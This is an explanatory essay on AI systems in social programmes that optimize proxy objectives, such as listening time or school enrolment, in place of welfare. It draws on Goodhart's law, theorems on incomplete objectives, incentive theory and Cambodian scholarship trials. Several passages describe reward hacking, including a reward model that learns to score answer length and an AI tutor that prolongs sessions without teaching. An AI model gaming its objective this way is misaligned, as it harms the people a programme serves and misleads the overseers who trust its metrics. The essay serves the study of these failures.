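# When AI systems in social programmes optimize proxies for community welfare

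## What a proxy objective is and why social programmes use them

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that people build a system to raise as a stand-in for what they want. Social programmes that use artificial intelligence (AI) depend on such quantities. For example, the Indian charity ARMMAN wants healthy mothers and babies, and it sends pregnant women and new mothers short recorded health messages by phone. Many stop listening, so health workers ring some of them in person. There are far more mothers than workers, so software called SAHELI picks whom to ring each week. The software has a log of which messages played and for how long, but no data on anybody's health. ARMMAN counts a mother as engaged in any week in which she hears more than 30 seconds of at least one message, and the software schedules calls to keep that count as high as possible over time. *Decisions and Deployment*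 (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system served more than 350,000 mothers after its launch in April 2022. The paper calls listening "a strong proxy" and names changed health behaviour as the ultimate metric.

How much a woman listens to health messages may not reflect her health. She may hear every message about iron tablets but be unable to afford them. Another woman may skip the messages because her sister, a nurse, has already told her everything in them. This kind of gap is called objective misspecification, where the stated objective differs from the intended goal, so doing better on the first can mean doing worse on the second. With phone calls, the more likely harm is indirect, because calling someone who would not benefit from listening more means that someone else does not get that call.

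Goodhart's law, a related idea that people often confuse with this one, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. It describes measures that were good at first, whereas an objective can be misspecified from the start. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote Charles Goodhart's original wording, which concerned statistical regularities that collapse under pressure "for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that such a regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. For example, mothers who chose to listen may well have had healthier babies, but mothers who listen because a health worker rang them may not.

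The thing the proxy stands in for needs a definition too. Community welfare means how well the lives of the people a programme affects go, including those it leaves out, once somebody has settled how to weigh their gains and losses. That last condition carries a good deal. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, write it in a form common in welfare economics:

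welfare of a policy = average over everyone of (w × u)

Here u is how much a person benefits under the policy, and w is that person's welfare weight, the importance the planner gives to a gain for them relative to the same gain for someone else. Setting w to 1 for everyone is also a choice. ARMMAN's software scores 1 for each engaged mother and 0 for each mother who is not, so a week of listening by a woman with a dangerous pregnancy counts as much as a week of listening by a woman with an easy one. This equal weighting follows from the scoring, even if nobody decided it was right.

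People disagree about who should choose the weights. Rosenfeld and Xu assign this choice to a "social planner", real or imagined, who represents society's preferences. Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Envisioning Communities*, want the affected community to decide what counts as good. They also reject adding up net benefits without regard to who gets them, because a large enough total can hide serious harm to a minority. They prefer Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach, which focuses on what people are actually free to do and be. Weights meet part of the objection, since a planner may count a poor family's gain several times over, but a big enough gain for some can still outweigh the loss of a liberty by others. Thirty seconds of audio is not welfare on either account.

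### The results chain

Evaluators classify a measure by its position on a results chain, the assumed path from what a programme spends, through what it delivers and what people do, to how their lives change. The World Bank's *Impact evaluation in practice*, a handbook for officials and evaluators, separates the inputs, activities and outputs that an agency directly controls from the later results, which depend on how people respond. Agencies name the links inconsistently, according to INTRAC's *Outputs, outcomes and impact* (2023), a guide for charities. A five-link version separates service use from the outcomes it should bring, which helps because many AI systems target service use.

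| Link | Phone messages | Schooling | Small loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Staff, recordings, phone lines | Teachers' pay, buildings | Capital, loan officers |
| Outputs | Messages sent, calls placed | School places, textbooks | Loans on offer |
| Use | Listening time | Enrolment, attendance | Loan uptake, repayment |
| Outcomes | Supplements taken, clinic visits | Reading and arithmetic | Business profit, household income |
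| Welfare | Health of mother and child | The lives pupils go on to lead | How well everyone in the household lives |

Listening time, enrolment and loan uptake all belong to the use step of the chain. They record what people did with an offer, which makes them more informative than a count of things delivered, but two steps still separate them from welfare. Predicted poverty is harder to place because it resembles a measure of welfare but describes the household before the programme has done anything. Programmes use it to select households, and it doesn't measure what happens to them afterwards. Two equally poor families may benefit very differently from the same cash if, for example, one has a sick child.

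Measures of final outcomes are also imperfect. OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) describes an indicator as "always approximate only", and it needs interpretation even when assessed accurately.

### Why programmes settle on early links

Early links in the chain are cheap and quick to measure because staff already keep enrolment and patient records to run the programme. These early results are also easier to credit to the programme. By the World Bank's rule of thumb, a good indicator should, among other things, reflect the project's own efforts and be something staff can collect promptly, often and at reasonable cost. A count of enrolled children meets these criteria. The Bank's handbook gives graduates' earnings as an example of a final outcome for a new mathematics curriculum, but earnings take years to appear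 and by then reflect much besides mathematics lessons. To credit the curriculum with a change in earnings, researchers would want a randomized trial, which assigns a programme by lottery so that they can attribute later differences between groups to it. The handbook recommends indicators all along the chain, but it is easier for an agency to measure only the early links.

Funders ask for early links too, and many require a planning format that goes back half a century. In 1969 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) commissioned consultants to examine how it evaluated its projects. Practical Concepts Incorporated's *The Logical Framework* (1979), the consultants' manual, lists the problems they found. Objectives were vague. Evaluators and project staff argued over what counted as a good result. Managers accepted that only ultimate benefits justified a project, but they did not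 want to answer for benefits that depended on so much outside their control.

The remedy was the logical framework, or logframe, a one-page grid. Its four rows, from bottom to top, are inputs, outputs, purpose and goal. Each step up is a hypothesis, such as that producing the outputs will achieve the purpose. The four columns list the objectives, the indicators of success, the data sources and the assumptions behind each step. In the manual's main example, a project trains farmers and sets up supplies of seed, fertilizer and credit (outputs) so that small farmers grow more rice (purpose) and earn more (goal). The consultants held the manager accountable for the inputs and outputs, which they called the manager's "manageable interest". The manager also had to do whatever a reasonable person would do to achieve the purpose and goal, but was not accountable for whether they were achieved.

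This division of responsibility is sensible, but it also shows managers which numbers matter for their careers. The consultants saw this danger. They wrote that planners often treated outputs as proof of purpose, such as citing a new school building as evidence of better education, and listed this among the most common weaknesses of logframes. They allowed proxy indicators where a survey would cost too much, but asked evaluators to check what else might affect the proxy. For example, high salaries among a vocational school's graduates may reflect good teaching, or only a shortage of workers with that skill. They also expected managers to tell superiors if rice harvests rose but a fall in the price kept incomes flat, even at the risk of losing the project.

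USAID introduced the logframe in 30 country programmes in 1970 and 1971, and Canada's aid agency decided in 1975 to apply it worldwide. Gasper's *Logical Frameworks* (2000) found that nearly all aid funders used it, usually as a requirement, and INTRAC's *The logical framework* (2015) still ranks it as the most common and most hotly debated planning tool in international development. Agencies adopted the logframe more readily than they heeded the consultants' cautions about it. Gasper describes "tunnel vision", or blindness to any effect outside the stated objectives, and "lock-frame", the habit of freezing the logframe and using it to hold recipients to account. A British aid official complained in 1994 that staff filled in the boxes at the last minute to secure funding. Gasper's verdict is still mixed, because the planning that the logframe replaced was often worse.

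Others blame the wider system of oversight. Natsios, a former head of USAID, argued in *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010) that compliance offices pushed the agency towards whatever it could count. He wrote that the programmes "most precisely and easily measured are the least transformational". That is too strong as a general rule, since vaccinations are easy to count and save lives, but the pressure he describes is real. Aspen Digital, a policy organisation, adds that definitions of success in these frameworks tend to reflect funders' values more than the lives of the communities.

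Programmes that use software have another reason to rely on proxies, because a system that picks names every week needs fresh weekly data on everyone it might pick. ARMMAN's phone logs supply that data automatically, whereas researchers had to interview mothers three months after their due dates to learn whether they were taking their supplements. ARMMAN also had evidence linking listening to health. According to *Beyond Listenership* (2025), it had already found better health among mothers and babies where mothers listened regularly, but it was not yet known whether the extra listening produced by the calls would affect health.

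### A wrong goal is not a wrong prediction

Rosenfeld and Xu describe a school that has money to help some of its students pass an exam they need to graduate. The school trains a model on its records of past participants to predict when help will be effective, and uses the predictions to choose new students. Suppose the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, is "passed the exam after getting help". The model may be inaccurate and pick students who then fail, which is a prediction error that better data may fix. The chosen students may not turn up, or the teaching may be bad, which are delivery problems for management to address. The label itself may also be the wrong thing to predict, in which case the objective is misspecified.

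A misspecified objective can misdirect help even when the model's predictions are perfect. Suppose two students are competing for one place on a support programme. The strong student has a 90% chance of passing without help and 95% with it, while the weak student has a 20% chance without help and 60% with it. A model that perfectly predicts each student's chance of passing with help would rank the strong student first. But help would raise the strong student's chance by 5 percentage points and the weak student's by 40, eight times as much. A less accurate model that made random errors would sometimes give the place to the weak student.

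The school could fix this by changing the label to the gain in the chance of passing, but Rosenfeld and Xu point out that the model would still not account for how much each student benefits from a pass. One student may have a job in the family shop whether or not they pass, while another cannot start nursing college without the certificate. Maximizing accuracy also implies an aim that few schools would state. Rosenfeld and Xu show that it is equivalent to maximizing a welfare function in which each person benefits only from a correct prediction about themselves, and everyone benefits by the same amount and has equal weight.

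SAHELI's engineers also faced a smaller proxy problem within their own system. They trained their first model to predict mothers' listening patterns as accurately as possible. Their goal was to increase listening, so they trained a later model directly on how much listening its choice of calls would produce. Verma and colleagues describe this as removing the mismatch between accuracy and listening. It did not address the possible mismatch between listening and health, which no further work on the model could have removed.

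### Three forms of AI system

Many programmes use AI for targeting, or choosing which people or households receive a limited benefit. The system gives each applicant a score, and the programme serves those on one side of a cut-off. An older method of this kind is the proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from easily observed traits such as housing and assets. Such scores lead to exclusion errors, where someone who should receive the benefit is left out, and inclusion errors, where someone who should not receive it does. Programmes usually count both kinds of error by comparing their decisions with the label, so a bad score can appear accurate if the label is wrong.

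SAHELI is a different type of system, one that schedules help over time. It uses a restless bandit, a model for repeatedly choosing which few of many people to help when everyone's state changes whether or not they get help. The model compares how each mother's listening is likely to change with a call and without one. This improves on ranking people by risk, because the mother most likely to stop listening may be one who wouldn't resume even if called.

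Assistants that talk to users are the newest form. FarmerChat, from the organisation Digital Green, answers smallholders' questions by voice, text and image. Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation* reports that it has reached about 1.6 million farmers in six countries and handled 16 million interactions. An assistant's proxy objective may not appear in its code. It can come instead from the measures the team uses to test each new version, which are often sign-ups and queries. Randomized trials of FarmerChat's effect on farmers are still under way. Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) describes four levels of evaluation for such tools: whether the model performs as intended, whether people keep using the product, whether their thinking and behaviour change, and whether development outcomes improve. The second level corresponds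 to use on the results chain, and the playbook warns that students can use a tutoring app heavily without learning.

Social programmes used imperfect measures of welfare long before AI, but AI changes how a bad measure does harm. People could dispute or ignore a logframe indicator in a report, whereas an AI system turns its measure directly into decisions. One line defining the reward governs calls to hundreds of thousands of women, and the schedule renews weekly, long before a study of anyone's health could finish. Frontline staff also lose discretion. A health worker choosing whom to call can favour a woman who sounded unwell last time, for reasons that no log records. She can also favour her friends, so losing this discretion has some benefit, and a written objective can be inspected in a way that her reasons cannot. But the 1979 manual relied on a manager to notice and report that harvests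 had risen while incomes had not, and software that maximizes harvests will continue to do so until a person checks incomes.

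## How raising a proxy can lower welfare

A misspecified objective can look sound for a long time. Suppose a cash programme has 100 staff hours a week to split between signing families up and following up to check that payments arrive and fix problems when they don't. Each hour of recruitment yields one sign-up. Call the number of sign-ups x and the hours of follow-up y. Neither does any good without the other, so let welfare equal the square root of xy. Software decides the split, and its proxy objective is x.

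| Sign-ups (x) | Follow-up hours (y) | Welfare, √(xy) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 30 |
| 30 | 70 | 46 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 30 | 46 |
| 90 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

If the programme starts with 10 sign-ups a week, each additional sign-up raises welfare until the total reaches 50. An evaluator who studied this period would correctly report that welfare rises with sign-ups. Beyond 50, each additional sign-up lowers welfare because the loss in follow-up is larger than the benefit it adds. Welfare falls back to its starting level at 90 sign-ups and to zero at 100, when the programme reports its highest figures.

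### A model of incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the general case. In the model, the world has L attributes, and people want more of each. A designer gives an AI system a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The system changes the world step by step towards the highest feasible value of the proxy.

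Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. Suppose the software stopped with some follow-up hours left. It could move one of those hours to recruitment and get a higher score, so it had not reached the maximum. This happens even if the software has no data on follow-up.

A second theorem gives two conditions under which driving an omitted attribute to its minimum lowers welfare. The first is a mathematical property called compactness, which loosely means that a big enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce compactness, when each extra unit of an attribute adds less and less welfare for the resources it uses. The second condition is that the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, given compactness, for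 any level of welfare, however bad, a low enough minimum guarantees that maximizing the proxy will leave welfare below that level.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates its model with a system that recommends content online. The designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Welfare is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best feasible result is 5 of each, a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement and the other two fall to zero, the system can reach about 7.1 of each, a total of about 14. In the simulation, welfare rises at first, levels off and then falls, whichever two attributes the designers put in the proxy.

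Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in welfare. In the staff-hours example, the programme would reserve 90 hours for follow-up. That prevents the collapse but also the rise from 30 to 50, because the programme is already using all its hours. Attributes that nobody has listed are also hard to protect.

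The other remedy is to review the proxy at regular intervals and either revise it or switch the system off. At each review, the designer chooses the attributes that currently add most to welfare for the resources they use. At 10 sign-ups, another hour of recruitment adds about 1.5 to welfare and an hour of follow-up adds about 0.17, so recruitment is the right target. At 50 sign-ups, the two gains are equal, and the designer should switch the system off. This remedy works only if the system moves slowly between reviews and does not destroy resources for trivial gains. Under further assumptions, combining the two remedies leads to the best feasible outcome.

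### Four ways a proxy breaks down

Raising a proxy can also lower welfare for reasons other than competition for resources. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms that can break the link between a proxy and its goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the score. A programme that picks the applicants with the highest scores picks people who would benefit a lot, but also people whose scores are too high by mistake. Suppose the score is the sum of true benefit and an independent error, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the programme has places for a tenth of applicants. If staff could see true benefit and choose by it, the average benefit among the people they chose would be 1.75 standard deviations above the average for all applicants. If they choose by score, it is only 1.24 above.

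The top tenth of any bell curve averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. The score has a variance of 2 and so a standard deviation of 1.414, which means the chosen applicants average 1.755 × 1.414 = 2.48 on the score. Benefit and error each contribute half of that average, or 1.24.

So noise removes 29% of the possible gain, but choosing by score is still far better than a lottery, which would average zero. Selecting only the top 1% by score raises the average to 1.88. Errors like these reduce the gain from selection but don't make it harmful.

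*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) confirms that bell-curve errors produce only a very weak effect. But if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme benefits, the proxy and the goal can become negatively correlated among the highest scores. Suppose 10,000 households apply for aid, and clerks accidentally leave several zeros off the incomes of ten random households. Those ten now have the lowest recorded incomes, though they are no poorer than average. A programme with 1,000 places wastes at most ten on them, but a programme with only ten places gives them all to these households and so does no better than a lottery.

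Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI cannot tell in advance which kind of error they face, because nobody can write down the true goal. Staff in a benefit programme are in a better position because they can visit the ten households at the top of the list.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization takes the proxy outside the range in which anyone has observed it. Suppose an evaluator of the cash programme has data only from weeks with between 10 and 30 sign-ups. Over that range, welfare rises from 30 to about 46, or about 0.8 per sign-up. A straight line through those points predicts welfare of about 101 at 100 sign-ups, but the true figure is 0. A relationship can also change abruptly at a threshold, as when the wind exceeds the speed that a gauge can measure.

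Causal Goodhart can arise when someone raises a proxy that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. Suppose a school has 200 pupils, half of whom have a relative who helps with schoolwork. Of the 100 with help, 80 attend regularly and 80 read well. Of the 100 without help, 20 attend regularly and 20 read well. The lessons are so poor that attendance makes no difference to reading within either group. The school's records will still show a strong link between attendance and reading. Of the 80 regular attenders with help, 64 read well, as do 4 of the 20 without help. In total, 68 of the 100 regular attenders read well, compared with 32 of the other 100 pupils.

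Now the school pays families for attendance, and all 200 pupils come. The number of good readers stays at 100, because the payments changed attendance but not help at home. A planner who trusted the records would have expected 136. If the school had chosen at random who attended, half of those who attended and half of those who didn't would read well, so attendance and reading would not be correlated. Some scholarships in Cambodia raised enrolment without raising test scores. A failure like this need not make any pupil worse off, but the money could have paid for better lessons.

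The same thing can happen in training AI. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses reward models, which learn to predict which answers people will prefer. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to score length. Optimizing for its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. An intervention can also weaken a real link between a proxy and the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a wind farm's turbines slow the wind that its builders had counted on.

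Adversarial Goodhart involves other people who have their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story in which British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, an applicant who learns that a poverty score counts motorcycles can leave theirs at a cousin's house, so the score favours people who know the formula. Researchers have run experiments on how applicants respond to such rules.

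### Paying staff for one task among several

Economists studied a similar problem with human workers long before anyone applied it to software. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of what the tests covered. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina had given pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

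In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks and receives a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus, because up to a point they do not mind working, and that the worker's burden depends only on total effort. A worker on a fixed wage then has no reason to prefer one task to another and will divide effort as the employer asks. With any bonus for the measured task, the worker puts all their effort into that task. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay no bonus.

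The cash programme fits this description, since welfare is zero without follow-up. If managers paid field officers for each sign-up, the officers would do no follow-up. If managers instead paid a flat wage and asked officers to split their time evenly between sign-ups and follow-up, welfare would be 50.

The conclusion changes when the tasks help each other. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning, a bonus for basic skills encourages both, and in the model the best bonus is larger when this connection is stronger. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest separating the tasks, so that one group of staff does the easily measured work, with strong incentives, and another does the rest. Holmström shared the 2016 economics prize, and the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) credits this model with changing how economists think about pay and job design.

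A field officer on a flat wage will still do some follow-up, but if a program's objective gives follow-up no value, nothing leads the program to schedule any. A flat wage has no direct equivalent for software, because a program without an objective has no basis for choosing. The closest equivalent is for managers to fix the hours for follow-up themselves and let the software decide only which families to visit in the remaining time.

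### When maximizing a proxy does harm

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts that omitted attributes fall to their minimum but criticizes the compactness condition. Neth argues that the condition is in one respect too weak to guarantee harm, because the minimum may not be low enough. In Neth's example, value is the sum of two competing goods, happiness and beauty. Maximizing happiness alone leaves no beauty and a total value of about 4.25. This is a small improvement if the starting point is 2 of each, a total of 4, but a loss if it is 3 of each, a total of 6.

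Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any measure of welfare that has a lower limit. In the staff-hours example, welfare cannot fall below zero, so the second theorem does not cover that case, even though maximizing sign-ups is plainly harmful.

Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best feasible outcome contains more than the minimum of some attribute the proxy omits. Maximizing the proxy then cannot produce the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present. The stricter condition, *Actual Balance*, holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible outcome with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing would.

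The cash programme meets both conditions. Its best split includes 50 hours of follow-up, and no number of sign-ups can make up for a lack of follow-up. A campaign to give a single-dose vaccine that needs no aftercare might meet neither condition. If so, staff should spend every hour on injections.

Actual Balance is a practical test because it requires only a judgement about which outcomes are better, not a formula for welfare. Managers can ask whether families would be worse off than now if follow-up stopped completely, however many had signed up. The answer shows where optimization would end up, but not how soon harm would begin. For example, a programme that stops at 60 sign-ups, where welfare is 49, does little harm.

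Neth also doubts that revising the proxy is a workable remedy, because it requires knowing how much each attribute currently matters to welfare, and anyone who knew that would hardly need a proxy. Neth's more modest suggestion, "chill optimization", is to use the best available proxy, stop when things get worse, and then look for a better one. This requires only a sense of whether welfare is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to judge if the harm takes years to appear, or if a drought begins in the same season that the software is introduced.

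Adding the missing attributes to the proxy may not solve the problem either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied proxies that include everything people care about but trade one thing against another at the wrong rate. They proved that every outcome in which no attribute can rise without another falling, including the worst such outcome, can result from optimizing some proxy of this kind. Suppose the cash programme's software earned 2 points for each sign-up and 1 for each hour of follow-up. It would still put all 100 hours into sign-ups, even though its score includes both things that matter.

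Cross and colleagues also found that a high rate of agreement between a proxy and human judgement does not guarantee a good outcome. In one example, a railway junction has four possible settings. The proxy gives three of them exactly the value that people do, but it gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash. A junction with more switches would have far more settings, and a proxy could be wrong about only one in a million. Random checks would almost certainly miss that setting, but a system searching for the highest score would select it.

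These proofs show that disastrous proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues do not estimate how often training would produce one, and they concede that one of their constructions is not very natural. The results therefore give more reason to distrust agreement rates as a safety test than to expect disaster. They recommend exploring the quantilizer, among other designs, which chooses at random from the top fraction of options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. In the aid programme with ten typing errors, ten households drawn at random from the 1,000 with the lowest recorded incomes would probably include none of the errors.

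### Do real attributes come apart?

Critics of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model object that it assumes trade-offs. In practice, many things people care about rise and fall together. Software usually has a few possible actions, each of which affects many attributes. For example, a field officer who visits a home to sign up one family member can also ask whether another's payment arrived. Where attributes are linked like this, raising the proxy also raises others, and the system may not be ingenious enough to raise the proxy alone.

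The staff-hours example can show how much overlap there must be for this objection to hold. Suppose a share s of every recruitment hour also counts as follow-up, so welfare becomes √(x(y + sx)). Putting all 100 hours into recruitment then gives welfare of 100√s.

- If s is one half, full recruitment gives welfare of 71, and no other split does better. Sign-ups are then the right thing to maximize.
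- If s is one fifth, full recruitment gives 45. That is better than the 30 at the start but below the best possible result, 56.
- If s is less than one eleventh, full recruitment leaves families worse off than they were at the start.

A small overlap is therefore enough to prevent harm in this case, and the objection has merit. But maximizing the proxy is the best policy only when the overlap is large.

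The overlap must also persist as the system optimizes the proxy. Officers under pressure to sign people up may shorten their visits. A system that can design its own outreach may find that a link in a text message recruits families without any visit, which would reduce s to zero. The better a system is at finding easy ways to raise its proxy, the more likely it is to find one that does not improve the other attributes. A proxy that was good enough for one version of the software may therefore not be good enough for the next, unless the designers improve the proxy too.

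The objection is more convincing for systems that can take few actions. ARMMAN's SAHELI only chooses whom to call, so it can waste a call but cannot make the health messages longer or more entertaining to keep people on the line. An AI tutor writes every reply, so it has many ways to prolong a session without teaching anything.

The objection holds only if the actions that raise the proxy also raise the omitted attributes by enough to matter, across the whole range the system will reach. They must do so for the people the programme leaves out as well as those it serves. Past correlations cannot establish this, as the school found when it paid for attendance. Testing it requires raising the proxy and measuring the other attributes. For the cash programme, that means checking how much follow-up a recruitment visit still includes when officers are rushing to make 90 sign-ups a week.

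## School enrolment and learning

Education researchers have tested several times whether raising enrolment, a proxy for learning, also raises learning. Enrolment is a reasonable proxy because children have to be in school to learn there, and in many countries people with more schooling do better on tests. But many children attend for years without learning to read, a problem that was the theme of the World Bank's World Development Report 2018. The latest global estimate, in the UN Statistics Division's *Extended Report 2026 Goal 4* (2026), is that 58% of pupils at the end of primary school in 2019 could read at a minimum level.

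UNICEF's *70 per cent of 10-year-olds in 'learning poverty'* (2022) gives a higher, better-known figure of 70% for low- and middle-income countries, up from 57% before the pandemic. However, the World Bank's *learning poverty measure* counts children who are out of school as well as pupils who cannot read. Neither figure shows what would happen if a programme brought more children into school.

### A formula for predicting dropout

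In the mid-2000s, Cambodia's government offered poor children scholarships for lower secondary school, grades 7 to 9. *School Enrollment, Selection and Test Scores* (Filmer and Schady, 2009) describes how a predictive formula chose the recipients. All sixth-grade pupils in the primary schools that fed 100 selected secondary schools answered 26 questions on a form about their households, including their parents' education, whether the home had a toilet and what the family owned. A firm in the capital combined the answers into a dropout-risk score. The weights came from a national household survey and reflected how well each trait predicted that a child who finished grade 6 would not start grade 7.

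Each large secondary school offered scholarships to the 50 applicants at greatest risk, and each small school offered them to 30. About 3,800 of the 26,537 applicants received an offer. Families got the money only if the child enrolled, attended regularly and passed each grade. The scholarship was worth 2 to 3% of what a typical recipient household consumed.

The formula predicted failure to enrol, so it did not measure what a child knew or might learn. It also did not estimate how much a scholarship would change a child's chance of enrolling. Roughly four in five recipients would have been in school without one.

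Filmer and Schady compared children just on either side of each school's cut-off. Comparing all recipients with all other applicants would have been misleading because the formula deliberately picked poorer children. If a school offers 50 scholarships, the 50th and 51st children on its list have nearly the same score, but only the 50th gets an offer. A sudden jump in an outcome at the cut-off is therefore probably due to the scholarship. This method measures the effect on children near the cut-off, which may differ from the effect on those at greatest risk.

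The offer raised enrolment and attendance by about 25 percentage points, although the household survey alone showed a 19-point rise in enrolment. The effect was larger than that of Mexico's far more generous cash transfers. Recipients spent 5.6 more hours a week in school and had completed about a quarter of a year more schooling. Yet 18 months after applying, they did no better in mathematics or vocabulary than similar children without scholarships. The researchers gave these tests at home, to children in and out of school. Results from classroom tests alone would have been hard to interpret, because the scholarships had changed which children were in school.

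### Why scores did not rise

Filmer and Schady's explanation is that the extra pupils learned little from the lessons on offer. Stronger pupils tend to stay in school with or without a scholarship, so the scholarships made the most difference to weaker pupils, who are normally more likely to drop out. If so, enrolment and test scores had been correlated partly because abler children stayed in school longer, which would be an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law.

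Among pupils without scholarships, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a test were 6.7 percentage points less likely to leave school between grades 7 and 8. Among recipients the difference was only 2.6 points, so the scholarships had removed much of the usual tendency for weaker pupils to leave. Nearly all the recipients whom the scholarships kept in school between those grades had scored below the median.

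The evidence that these pupils learned little is less direct, because nobody tested them before the scholarships began. The first test came at the end of grade 7, so a low score could mean that a pupil had started far behind, had learned little during the year, or both.

Overcrowding is another possible explanation, since many new pupils arriving at once can make it harder for everyone to learn. But Filmer and Schady found that recipients in large schools, which had received 20 more scholarships than small ones, did no worse after allowing for school size. Recipients also did no better in schools where they made up only a small share of the grade. They did no better where teachers had more education or experience either, though Filmer and Schady admit that these are crude measures of quality.

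These results suggest that slightly improving the same schools would not have helped much. Teaching aimed at pupils who have fallen behind might help more. Filmer and Schady cite a programme in India that gave low-performing pupils tutors and raised their scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil past about 12% of the others. So "low ability", the paper's term for a low underlying test score, should not be read as an inability to learn.

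*The Medium-Term Effects of Scholarships in a Low-Income Country* (Filmer and Schady, 2014) followed up with children when they would have been in grade 11. Those offered scholarships had completed 0.6 more grades than those who were not, but the study found no significant effect on test scores, employment or earnings.

### Choosing pupils by merit or by poverty

A later Cambodian programme compared two rules for selecting scholarship recipients. *Long-Term Impacts of Alternative Approaches to Increase Schooling* (Barrera-Osorio, de Barros and Filmer, 2019) followed a randomized trial that began in 2008 in 209 primary schools. In 51 schools, the half of fourth-graders with the highest scores on a test of Khmer and mathematics qualified for scholarships. In another 53, the poorest half qualified. The remaining 105 schools were the comparison group. The scholarships paid about $20 a year for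 three years.

Pupils in every school took the test and answered the questions about poverty, so the researchers knew which children in the comparison schools would have qualified under each rule. They could also see whether the type of scholarship made a difference for poor children with high scores, who would have won a scholarship under either rule.

Nine years later, when the participants were about 21, those with offers had completed 0.24 more grades on average, and their primary school completion rate was 8 percentage points higher. Their average score on an index of four cognitive tests was 0.05 standard deviations higher, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the two selection rules had quite different results. The table gives effects in standard deviations.

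| Outcome | Merit scholarships | Poverty scholarships |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling, all recipients | +0.14 | +0.25 |
| Cognitive tests, all recipients | +0.13 | −0.04 |
| Well-being, all recipients | +0.23 | +0.08 |
| Cognitive tests, poor children with high scores | +0.23 | +0.04 |

If the government had measured only schooling, it would have had a slight reason to prefer the poverty scholarships, although the difference in schooling could be due to chance. Cognitive scores were better under the merit scholarships, and chance is unlikely to explain that difference.

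The last row is the most informative because it compares similar children. Filmer and Schady's explanation, that scholarships draw in weaker pupils, cannot account for a difference between two groups of poor children who had all scored well. Barrera-Osorio and colleagues suggest that the scholarship's label mattered. A child told she had won a merit award may have worked harder, or her parents and teachers may have invested more in her. The trial did not establish which of these happened.

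Neither kind of scholarship clearly improved work or pay. Recipients were slightly more likely to have a job, and their estimated earnings were lower, but the estimates were too noisy to establish a real fall. Many people are only starting their careers at 21. The researchers also failed to reach 28% of their sample, and the rate differed by about 8 percentage points between scholarship and comparison schools. They found no sign that the kinds of people missing differed between the two groups, but the results are less secure than those of a trial that tracked nearly everyone.

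Barrera-Osorio and colleagues conclude that a programme need not sacrifice equity for efficiency, since poor children gained most from the merit scholarships. But poor children with low scores get nothing under the merit rule. Whether that rule is better for the community depends partly on how much weight is given to those children's welfare.

### When test scores and well-being disagree

Across both types of scholarship, well-being rose by 0.16 standard deviations, but cognitive scores and earnings did not clearly rise. The well-being index combined household assets with people's own ratings of their social status, health, mental health, quality of life and satisfaction with life. An evaluator would have judged the programme a failure on average by looking only at tests, but a success by asking people about their lives.

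One interpretation is that schooling brings benefits that the tests miss. Finishing primary school may bring respect or confidence, which a test of number sequences would not detect.

The merit label may also have changed how people rate themselves. The largest clear gain was in perceived social status, which people reported by placing themselves on a ladder relative to others in their community. Someone who won an award at school may choose a higher rung even if their life is no better in other respects. Status is also relative, so one person's gain may lower a neighbour's standing. But a change in how people rate their status cannot be the whole explanation, because ratings of health and quality of life also improved.

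The results for cognition and well-being differ less than the averages suggest. Recipients of merit scholarships improved in both, while recipients of poverty scholarships had no clear gain in either. Boys also improved in both, while girls had no clear gain in either, despite gaining at least as much schooling as boys. The poverty scholarships are therefore weak evidence that enrolment improved lives in ways that tests could not detect. For the merit scholarships, the gains in well-being add to the evidence of benefit from the tests.

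### Where access rose and learning held up

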